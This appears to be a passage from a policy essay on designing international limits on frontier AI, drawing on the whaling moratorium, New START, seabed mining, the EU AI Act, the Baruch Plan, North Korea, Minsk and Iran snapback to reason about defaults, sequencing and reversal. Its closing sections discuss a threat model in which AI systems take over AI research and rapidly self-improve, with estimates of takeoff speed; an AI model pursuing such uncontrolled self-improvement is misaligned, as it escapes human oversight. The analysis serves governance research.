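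Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a court should guard against its abuse. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government can never use the power, and said the company was open to discussing the standard. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue later, because some AI disasters can't be undone.

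The standard of proof for blocking a model should depend on how much harm the model could do. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *C* the loss from blocking a safe one. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If *H* and *C* are equal, the government should block the model when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, which is the usual standard of proof in American civil cases. If *H* is 99 times *C*, the government should block the model when the chance of danger exceeds 1%. A court that required a probability above 50% would allow the release of models with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe.

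The calculation assumes that officials estimate *p* honestly. After the Commerce Department restricted its newest models without a clear explanation, Anthropic had reason to doubt this. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this concern. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them. But the Secretary would also judge whether the company had met them, so the company could end up in a position like Iraq's unless a court was willing to intervene.

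Both bills create emergency powers to stop models that companies may otherwise build freely. A staged plan could include a similar power, allowing a short suspension on modest evidence and setting a higher standard for each renewal. Before a move to a looser phase, the developer should have to show that the next systems would be safe, since it holds most of the evidence and would otherwise benefit from skipping the difficult tests.

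## Deciding what happens when no decision is reached

Blocking a decision is usually easier than making one. Where every party must agree, a government that wants change has to persuade all the others, while one that opposes it only has to say no or stay away. When decision-makers disagree, the default takes effect, so those who prefer it have little reason to compromise.

The default also affects the deals that governments do reach. Suppose Norland and Sudria are reviewing their limit of 100 drones, which they can change only by agreement. Norland wants 300 and Sudria wants to keep 100. If the limit stays when they disagree, Sudria can keep it at 100 by refusing every proposal. If the limit lapses instead, and Norland could then build 500 drones, Sudria would do better to accept 300, even though the evidence about the drones is the same in both cases.

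### Limits that stay: the whaling moratorium

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 season. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* put the ban under review "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, the commission would assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider other catch limits. But the text did not specify what would happen if members could not agree on other limits, so the limits stayed at zero.

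The International Whaling Commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a formula for safe catch limits. The commission's *Final Press Release* (1994) reports that members accepted the formula in May 1994 but would not consider any limit above zero until they had finished other work, including a system of inspectors and observers. Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994) judged that the ban might be less than a year from ending.

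Supervision then became the obstacle. The International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) lists what members had still not settled in 2001: how many international observers to use, how to track ships, how quickly whalers must report their catches, how to run a DNA register of every whale killed, how to check the origin of whale products on sale, and who would pay. These questions mattered because Soviet fleets had killed more than 100,000 whales without reporting them.

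But members that wanted the ban to last had no reason to settle them. When the chair withdrew a vote on the supervision scheme in July 2001, Greenpeace's *Revised Management Scheme vote withdrawn* (2001) praised the commission for not agreeing to something that would have let commercial whaling resume. Governments abandoned the talks in 2006 after twelve years, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the campaign group EIA UK.

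The International Whaling Commission's voting rule kept either side from winning. A binding change needs three-quarters of the votes, and Discover Wildlife's *International Whaling Commission* describes the membership as roughly evenly split. In 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban on commercial whaling "no longer necessary", but it had no legal effect. If all 89 current members voted, 23 could block any binding change, including one that protected more whales. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that a proposal for a new South Atlantic sanctuary failed again at the commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026. A resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling was not adopted either.

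Meanwhile, the whaling countries found ways around the ban. A commission rule does not bind a member that objects to it in time. Norway objected and still hunts commercially, as does Iceland, which has a reservation to the ban (NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*). Japan also objected, but Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight* recounts that it dropped its objection when the United States threatened to bar it from American fishing grounds. Japan then used an article of the whaling convention that lets each government issue permits to kill whales for research. It killed 17,637 whales under these permits between 1987 and 2019.

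In 2018, the members rejected a proposal to set catch limits for certain species and declared that the commission's purpose was to conserve whales. Japan left the next year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Campaigners credit the ban with saving whales, and catch figures support this. EIA UK counts more than 44,000 whales killed since 1986, fewer than whalers killed in single years of the early 1960s. But the ban was not the only cause, since the commission had already protected blue and humpback whales in the 1960s and demand for whale meat has fallen.

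Whaling countries believe the commission broke a promise, because they waited years for the science that the 1982 text called for and then had to meet a condition on supervision that the text did not mention. Their supporters add that the commission's scientists had never advised a complete ban. Strictly, the commission had promised only to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider changing it, and it did both, though late. But a government asked to accept a temporary limit can point to this one, which has lasted forty years. A drafter can avoid the complaint by listing every condition at the start, including supervision, and starting work on the inspection system at the same time as the science.

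### Limits that lapse: New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. The treaty ran for ten years and allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021 (Breaking Defense, 2026). It would then end in February 2026 unless they made a new agreement.

Russia suspended its compliance with New START in February 2023, saying it could not allow inspections of its nuclear sites, but promised to keep to its limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump called it a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

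No binding limits replaced it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. Either country can abandon that arrangement without notice, and neither can inspect the other.

Letting a treaty lapse can clear the way for a better one. New START did not include China, and it did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which American officials considered an intolerable disadvantage. Trump wanted a new treaty that covered more. But the expiry gave China no new reason to join, since China has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). When the three presidents met in Shenzhen nine months after the treaty ended, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable,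 and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

The American government did not have to do anything to end New START. If the treaty had continued by default, the government would have had to invoke its extraordinary-events clause to leave. It might have done so, as it did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but it would have had to defend the choice in public. A treaty with no end date might also have been harder to agree on in 2010, so the drafters did not necessarily choose badly.

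### A deadline that did not force a decision: seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Normally, its members have to agree on rules before commercial mining can begin, so a country opposed to mining could try to delay the rules forever. A 1994 agreement includes a "two-year rule" that was meant to prevent this. A state that sponsors a mining company may ask the authority's council, a body of 36 member states, to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the company's plan even though the rules are unfinished.

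Nauru, a Pacific island state, invoked the rule in mid-2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations, but mining did not start because the company had not applied. The members also disagreed about whether the rule obliged the council to approve a plan or let it refuse one after considering it. That month the council declared that commercial mining should not go ahead without rules, and set itself a target of 2025. It missed that target and delayed the rules again in July 2026 (Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*).

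A deadline puts pressure only on parties that dislike what happens when it passes. Countries opposed to mining would have faced pressure if missing the deadline had guaranteed approval. Because the rule's wording was in dispute and there was no application to consider, they could let the deadline pass and lose nothing. The rule did give Nauru one advantage, the choice of when to start the countdown.

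The 1994 agreement has a stronger default for a later stage. If the authority's legal and technical experts recommend a mining plan and the council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the recommendation takes effect. Opponents of mining therefore have to assemble a majority to block the plan, and the applicant benefits from delay.

The Metals Company then turned to the United States, which has never joined the seabed treaty. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, and the company applied within days. By September 2026, the US ocean agency, NOAA, had certified the company's exploration application, a step before a licence. Conservation groups sued, saying NOAA had not published the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration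 Permit*, 2026). A second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., had passed an earlier check in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

In November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary law would still oblige the United States to prevent pollution and assess the environmental impact beforehand. But the permit would not come from the seabed authority, whose members could not make a non-member wait while they kept postponing their own rules.

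### A start date tied to unfinished standards: the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the rules would tighten if legislators did nothing. Requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Companies were supposed to show compliance mainly by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies had fallen behind, and some member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the rules apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or twelve months after for AI in products. The rules would apply by 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2028 for AI in products, even if the standards were not ready.

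This was a sensible attempt to avoid enforcing rules that nobody knew how to follow, and the final deadlines limited the delay. But it gave companies that wanted more time a reason to hope the standards would be written slowly, and industry experts help write them. Slow work could have delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by up to sixteen months. The arrangement also left companies unsure when they had to be ready.

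In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to drop the moving start and use the two latest dates as fixed start dates, mainly to give companies certainty. Under the agreed text, slow work on the standards no longer gives anyone extra time, and a company that wants to know how to comply has reason to want the standards finished.

The August deadline seems to have helped the negotiators agree, since companies would otherwise have faced the original rules without the standards. It worked better than the two-year rule because the consequence of missing it was clear and unwelcome to most of the negotiators. However, they responded by postponing the rules. Anyone who wants another postponement in 2027 can now try the same argument, so a fixed date will hold only if the legislature is willing to keep it.

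### Who gains from delay under a capability limit

The same three defaults are available for a limit on AI capabilities, and each rewards different people for preventing a decision.

| Default | Who gains from delay | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The limit stays | Governments that want it permanently; countries catching up to the limit; companies that sell the best permitted models; anyone building in secret | States that want to build leave, or use exemptions |
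| The limit lapses | Developers that have prepared to scale up; a government that wants to leave without taking the blame | Dangerous development resumes without a finding that it is safe |
| A deadline triggers a stated outcome | Whoever prefers that outcome; whoever chooses when the clock starts | The parties dispute the outcome, or postpone the deadline |

A limit that lapses unless renewed is less likely to last if governments have to renew it often. Suppose each renewal has an 80% chance of success, independent of the others. A limit with a five-year term needs three renewals to last twenty years, which gives it a 51% chance (0.8^3). With a two-year term it needs nine, and the chance falls to 13% (0.8^9). Real renewals may get easier as governments become used to them, or harder as the gains from leaving grow. Finke's plan, with its five-year term and two-year extension, would face a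 renewal vote early, while the organisation that writes its conditions was still new.

The case for letting limits lapse is strongest when the power to impose them is easy to abuse. An emergency order against one company's model should expire after a few weeks unless the government can justify it, because otherwise an official could keep a company shut down by doing nothing. The general limit in a staged plan is different because it binds everyone and the parties have already agreed to it. Ending it too early may also do permanent harm, so it should stay in force if the deciders fail to agree.

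A fixed compute threshold becomes a looser limit over time, because better algorithms allow developers to train more capable models with the same compute. A government that wanted looser limits could therefore get them by blocking every reduction. The default could be to lower the threshold each year by a published formula, unless the deciders voted to stop the reduction. The formula would sometimes be wrong, and lowering the threshold too fast would restrict harmless work, so an expert body should check the formula's estimate of algorithmic progress every year.

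If the limit stays in place when no decision is reached, the plan also needs some answer to the whaling countries' complaint. A state that has met the conditions and still can't get a decision may leave, and a state with the chips and researchers to build frontier models would do far more damage by leaving than Japan did. The parties can reduce this risk by making refusals harder to hide. The deciders would have to vote by a set date, an absent member would count as abstaining, and anyone who voted against relaxation after a favourable finding would have to publish a reason tied to the conditions in the text. A government could still refuse to agree, but it couldn't keep the limit in place just by staying away.

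The plan could also mildly discourage delay. If the certifier finds that the conditions hold and the deciders do not answer within six months, the parties could jointly carry out one contained training run at the next level, with the general limit unchanged. A state that blocked the decision by staying silent would lose some control, and all parties would get new evidence. The parties should approve the terms of the run in advance and share control of the site, because Japan undermined a similar exemption for research whaling by issuing its own permits and choosing the number of whales.

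Letting even a contained run go ahead without a decision permits something new by default, which is acceptable only while the safeguards can hold the model if the certifier is wrong. Near superintelligence, researchers may have no safeguards they can trust, so the parties should drop this exception and require an explicit decision for every run. A state that wanted to build would then have no remedy if a rival kept refusing, and it would have to consider that before signing.

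## Ordering the steps when each side must act

When a trigger requires steps from both sides, each wants to see the other's irreversible step before taking its own, so the plan can deadlock even if both want the outcome. A government can also more easily refuse to act if it can claim to be waiting for the other side.

Suppose Norland agrees to scrap 200 drones if Sudria opens its drone factories to inspectors. Each state values the other's step at 10 and loses 6 by taking its own, so each gains 4 if both act. A state that goes first loses 6 if the other doesn't follow. If *p* is the chance that the other follows, going first is worthwhile only when 4*p* is greater than 6(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 60%. If both states put the chance at 50%, neither will go first, even if both are honest.

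### Weapons or controls first: the Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it "into effective operation" and set punishments for violators. Baruch did not say who would certify that the controls were working.

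Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a cable from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. Baruch had already argued that nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb.

Each proposed order of steps left one side exposed. Under the American plan, one of the authority's first jobs was to survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveyors while the United States still had its bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were secretly building their own.

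These steps also differ in how easily a state can undo them. A country that destroys its bombs but keeps its factories and scientists can build more, but it cannot take back the locations of its mines once a rival knows them. Baruch therefore offered American secrets gradually, with enough information at once to explain the proposals and more after ratification and once the authority existed. He offered control over American facilities in stages. He also wanted the authority's charter to fix the stages or set out how to move between them, but the two governments never agreed on a charter.

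A halt in bomb production might have been a useful opening step. The United States could have reversed it if the Soviet Union had turned the surveyors away, and Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with better sequencing. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Delay also favoured the Soviet Union. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of the American wartime programme, had expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

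### Reactors or inspections first: North Korea

In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the *Agreed Framework*. North Korea had to freeze its reactors and its plutonium plant within a month, under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States would arrange for a consortium to build two modern reactors, with a target date of 2003. North Korea would also receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, until the first of these reactors was finished.

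North Korea's harder steps came later. When "a significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived, it had to comply fully with its IAEA inspection agreement, which meant letting inspectors establish how much plutonium it had already made. Under the supply contract, summarised in USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995), North Korea's spent fuel would start leaving the country when the components started to arrive. North Korea would begin dismantling its old reactors when the first new reactor was finished and complete the work when the second was.

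The early steps went fairly well. North Korea kept its plutonium facilities frozen for eight years, and American-funded teams finished sealing the spent fuel in containers in April 2000. An American negotiator had estimated that, without the freeze, two larger reactors under construction in 1994 could have produced enough plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year.

But the reactor project fell far behind. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, builders did not pour the first reactor's concrete until August 2002. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch 2002) reports that American officials expected the project to be ready for nuclear components by 2005. The IAEA said it would need three to four years to determine whether North Korea was in full compliance, so inspectors had to start in 2001 or 2002 to finish by 2005.

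The physicist David Albright noted that the framework did not yet require North Korea to take even early steps towards openness. Washington argued that waiting would delay the reactors further, and from July 2001 it threatened to suspend the project. "You have to start early," said the State Department's spokesman. As North Korea saw it, the Americans were years late with their part of the deal and wanted it to reveal its nuclear past ahead of schedule.

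The phrase "a significant portion" was also open to dispute. When the consortium ended the project in 2006, 34.5% of the work was done, according to NTI's *Geumho Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*, and the two sides could have disagreed about whether that was significant. A numerical threshold would have settled this, but to solve the scheduling problem the drafters also needed to set a start date for inspections, counted back from the planned delivery.

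The schedule was only one cause of the agreement's collapse. In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium stopped delivering oil in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January. Some American officials had also wanted to end the deal. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later called the enrichment intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". But after eight years, nearly all the irreversible steps were still to come, so neither side had much to lose by leaving.

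The argument over the order of steps then resumed. In November 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) described Washington's choice as either negotiating a new agreement or insisting that North Korea first carry out its existing inspection duties. By 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the United States was proposing quick dismantlement after a three-month preparatory period.

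### Elections or the border first: Minsk

In February 2015, while Russian-backed forces were fighting Ukrainian troops in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, France and Germany brokered an agreement in Minsk, the *Package of Measures for the Implementation of the Minsk Agreements* (2015). Under point 9, Ukraine would begin to regain control of its border with Russia the day after local elections in the separatist areas, and would have full control only after a political settlement, due by the end of 2015. The settlement was to include a new constitution that took account of the separatist areas, on terms agreed with their representatives.

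Point 10 required all foreign forces to leave Ukraine but gave no date. Point 12 required the elections to meet the standards of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which was monitoring the ceasefire.

Ukraine argued that elections could not be fair while foreign troops controlled the area, so the troops had to leave and Ukraine had to control the border first. Russia relied on point 9, which returns control of the border to Ukraine only after the elections. If both conditions applied, neither step could happen first.

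Point 9 of Minsk II fixed the order of the border step, which Russia wanted to delay, but the agreement set no date for the withdrawal that Ukraine wanted first. ECFR's *Ukraine, Russia, and the Minsk agreements* is therefore only half right to attribute the dispute partly to agreements that did not state the order of their provisions. Allan (2020), in *The Minsk Conundrum*, adds that the agreement never mentions Russia, although Russia's ambassador signed it, and that Russia used the omission to avoid responsibility.

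Diplomats tried to solve the problem with a simultaneous exchange. Under a formula named after Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, a law giving the separatist areas special status would take effect provisionally on election day and become permanent once the OSCE had found the elections largely free and fair. This made Ukraine's concession reversible and had an outside body certify the vote. But the elections would still have taken place before Russian troops left, which was Ukraine's main objection. President Zelenskyy signed a version in 2019 but backed down after an outcry at home.

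Allan argues that no order of steps could have worked, because Ukraine wanted to restore its sovereignty and Russia wanted to limit it. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 fits that view. Ukraine's leaders had also promised special status, which they probably could not deliver. Four officers died in riots in August 2015 when parliament took up a draft constitutional amendment that did not even mention special status. Before negotiating an order, a drafter should check that both sides accept the same end state and that each government has the power to carry out its steps.

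### Lowering the trust that a first step needs

If Norland and Sudria do want the same outcome, they can split their concessions into small steps. Norland could scrap its drones in ten lots of 20, and Sudria could open a tenth of its factories after each lot. Norland would risk 0.6 on the first lot instead of 6, and could still gain 4 if Sudria kept its word throughout. Going first is now worthwhile when 4*p* is greater than 0.6(1 − *p*), so *p* only has to be above 13%. If Sudria kept its word until the last lot and then cheated, Norland would still gain 3 overall.

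Splitting an exchange into parts works only if each part is useful by itself. Inspecting a tenth of the factories is useful, but a third of a reactor produces no electricity, so North Korea got no power from years of construction. The oil shipments worked better as a reward because each one was useful and the consortium could stop the next. Splitting the exchange also fails if one side leaves its hardest concession until the end, as the rich countries did with textile quotas.

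Simultaneous exchange suits physical objects. *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001) sets out a timeline in which North Korea would dismantle its old reactors in proportion to deliveries for the second new reactor. Information is harder to trade this way because neither side can give it back if the exchange breaks down.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable until both sides have done what they agreed to do. The third party needs real control over it. North Korea's sealed fuel stayed in North Korea, so when the inspectors left, the government still had enough material for several weapons. Storing the fuel in another country would have been safer, but North Korea would have had to give up its main bargaining asset years before it received a reactor.

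The written order should give every step a number or date and specify which steps can happen in parallel. It should also allow for how long the work takes. For example, the Agreed Framework could have required inspections to begin four years before the planned delivery of components, regardless of how far construction had progressed.

### Sequencing a limit on AI

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would need at least four steps. Both countries would declare their AI chips, install a system to verify how the chips are used, and freeze training runs above an agreed size. The United States would also ease its export controls on chips, which is probably what China would most want in return.

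| Step | Can a state undo it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | No, because the rival keeps the list | The number and location of chips, including secret or smuggled ones |
| Installing verification | Yes, but the rival would notice | Little if it shows only whether chips are busy; a great deal if inspectors see research |
| Freezing training | Yes, within days, but the lost time is gone | Very little |
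| Easing export controls | Only for future sales | Very little |

The freeze is a good opening step because it is easy to reverse and reveals no secrets. North Korea's freeze also came first, and it was the most successful part of that deal. Neither government could yet be sure that the other had stopped, so the first freeze should be short. If the United States observed a 60-day freeze and China did not, the United States would lose two months of a lead that Amodei estimates at six to twelve months at most. The freeze should lapse unless both governments renew it. Once verification is working, a cap that stays in force by default can replace it.

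Declaring chips is riskier because the list could help a rival plan sabotage. The two governments could reduce the risk by exchanging sealed declarations. For every 1,000 chips, each would record the location and serial numbers, add some random characters, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint would not reveal the record, but any change to the record would produce a different fingerprint. Each month, each side would choose some of the other's fingerprints at random, and the other would reveal those records and admit inspectors. Each government would learn the other's approximate chip total immediately but the locations only gradually.

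Verification can start with methods that reveal little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question employees and use AI to search company data. They would catch far more, but a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory, or the reverse, could also learn how to build better models. Introducing them later, or recruiting them from third countries, would be safer.

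Export controls are easier to relax in instalments than reactors were to build, because each shipment of chips is useful on its own. But chips already delivered would keep working for years if the deal collapsed. The United States could first offer Chinese companies rented computing power in monitored data centres, where it could cut off access if the deal failed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose rollout also starts with transparency, suggests access to shared computing clusters as an incentive to join its proposed coalition.

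Several proposals from 2026 aim to begin without trust. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and slow or pause specified work when the signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Cheating would have to be detectable and have consequences serious enough that complying was in each side's interest. This plan postpones the sacrifice of slowing or pausing work, but somebody has to be able to see the warning signs in both countries. Verification, the step that reveals the most about each side's work, would therefore have to come first.

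The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests starting with a less demanding step, sharing tests and safeguards. It argues that China could also offer its experience of regulating AI through compulsory registration and testing. If technical exchanges seem too risky, officials could discuss general approaches to testing instead. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists verification methods and shared protocols as suitable for joint research. This research would be a sensible first step, since both governments would need to trust the equipment before installing it. But a government could take part for years without limiting anything, so the plan should set an end date for the research.

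Put together, the opening of an agreement might read:

> On the first day, both states exchange sealed declarations and stop training above the limit for 60 days. They can renew this freeze by joint decision. Each month, each state selects 5% of the other's declared chips for monitoring, and the United States rents out computing power in proportion to the share monitored. When half of each state's chips are monitored, the freeze becomes a lasting cap and the United States begins quarterly chip sales in the amounts listed in the annex.

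At 5% a month, the two states would take ten months to reach half, so they would have to renew the trial freeze four times. The clause uses percentages because the United States owns far more chips than China. If the United States had, say, ten million chips and China had two million, and each opened 100,000 a month, China would finish in 20 months and the United States in more than eight years.

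The annex also has to settle the end state. If Beijing expected the chip sales to lead to equal computing power and Washington saw them as a modest reward, the two governments would have the same kind of dispute as the parties to the Minsk agreements. The American president should promise only the licences that the executive branch can grant without Congress.

The United States might still withhold each quarter's sales on the grounds that China could be hiding undeclared chips, and China could never prove that it was not. The agreement could require the United States to name a suspected site and ask to inspect it before delaying a sale. If China admitted the inspectors within a fixed time and they found nothing, the sale would go ahead.

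## Going back a phase, and responding to countries outside the agreement

A government will loosen a limit more readily if it can restore the limit later. It may need to do so because another party has cheated, or because the looser phase has turned out to be more dangerous than the certifier expected. A plan also has to deal with states that never joined. If one of them builds what the agreement forbids, the parties need a lawful way to respond, or the most worried parties will leave the agreement.

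### Snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

When the Security Council agreed in 2015 to lift its sanctions on Iran, Western governments expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to restore them. Resolution 2231 avoided this problem by changing what the Council would vote on.

Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was a significant breach. According to the United Nations (2025), the Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and if the resolution failed, all the old provisions applied again. If no member proposed such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to, according to the draft that the Council considered in 2025, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library.

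A veto could not protect a violator under this procedure. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution to keep them lifted, while Iran's supporters would have needed nine votes and no vetoes to pass it. But no outside body had to confirm the breach, so the outcome depended on which countries had the right to complain.

The United States tested that in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. UN restrictions on Iran's trade in conventional weapons were due to expire that October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the American government argued that the resolution named the United States as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change this. A memo published by Just Security (2020) called the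 attempt unlawful because the United States had explicitly ended its participation. Most Council members agreed with the memo's conclusion, and the president took no action on the complaint. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but hardly any other government applied them, and the next administration withdrew the claim. One sentence in the resolution saying whether a state that leaves the deal keeps its right to complain would have prevented the dispute.

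Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, complained on 28 August 2025. Their right to do so would have expired on 18 October, and the process took 30 days, so they had to start by mid-September. South Korea, as Council president, put forward the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted (Security Council Report's *Iran*, 2025). It failed without a veto on 19 September, when only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it (FDD's *UN Security Council Nixes Resolution to Halt Reimposition of Sanctions Against Iran*, 2025). A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until April 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions returned that weekend, 30 days after the complaint.

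The procedure worked as written, although the United Nations notes that several states rejected its validity. The UN sanctions committee got back its website and list of targets, but a government that considers the sanctions void has little reason to enforce them.

Snapback did not restore the deal's nuclear limits. The old resolutions it brought back were stricter than the deal, because they ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, but Iran rejected them. The deal recorded Iran's position that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. Iran had broken the limits years earlier, and by 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%. American and Israeli air strikes damaged its enrichment plants that June, but this was military action outside the agreement.

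Snapback can withdraw a reward, but it can't recover what the other side has already gained. It was also all or nothing. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and the Europeans waited six years to use a penalty that would probably end the deal. A drafter could add smaller steps, so that a first complaint halts the next planned relaxation and the earlier limits return only if the complaint isn't resolved.

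### Why an AI phase is hard to reverse

Governments can restore sanctions because sanctions are their own decisions, but much of what a looser AI phase produces is information, which can be copied. A state that has to give up a model could delete its weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies.

Even honestly deleting the model would not restore the earlier position, because the researchers would still know how they had trained it. Algorithms would also have improved in the meantime, so the parties would have to set the compute cap lower than before to return to the old level of capability.

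Chips will also accumulate if a plan limits training but not the construction of computing clusters. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on clusters by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion. Owners can use the new chips to serve customers, then switch many of them to training within days if the plan collapses.

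Governments can reverse some parts of a looser phase by withdrawing permission to train, cutting off customers' access to a model, or switching off a monitored data centre. A plan can therefore require developers to keep the weights of any newly permitted model inside monitored data centres for the first year or two, and to publish nothing that would let others rebuild it. Outside scientists would learn less during that time, and the few companies holding the model would have more power over everyone else.

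### The dry-tinder objection

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought applies the problem of accumulating chips to Plan A, which holds back software improvements from about 2030 but lets the world's stock of AI chips keep growing. He compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study the fire.

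The danger is a takeoff, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. Davidson uses the planners' estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes a takeoff about five times faster. In Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033, or two tenfold increases, so a takeoff that began after a collapse that year would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 compute has grown another hundredfold, and a takeoff would be 5^4, or about 600, times faster.

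Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, gave a lower estimate on Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, of about three times faster for each tenfold increase. The table applies both rates to a takeoff that would have lasted a year at the 2030 level of compute.

| Year of collapse | Growth in compute since 2030 | Takeoff at five times per tenfold | Takeoff at three times per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
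| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The shortest of these times are doubtful because some research steps probably have to happen one after another, however many chips are available. If such steps took up a tenth of the year-long takeoff, more chips could not shorten it to less than about five weeks, which would still leave governments little time to react.

Algorithms, as well as chips, could fuel a takeoff. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also have the means to attempt a takeoff, and any of them might start one for fear that another was about to.

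How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous the alternative is. If an unregulated takeoff would almost certainly kill everyone, Davidson writes, speeding it up does little harm. If a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented a takeoff, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could make matters much worse. However, researchers would have had several more years to work on alignment before a collapse, so a faster takeoff might at least begin with safer systems.

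### Mutually assured compute destruction

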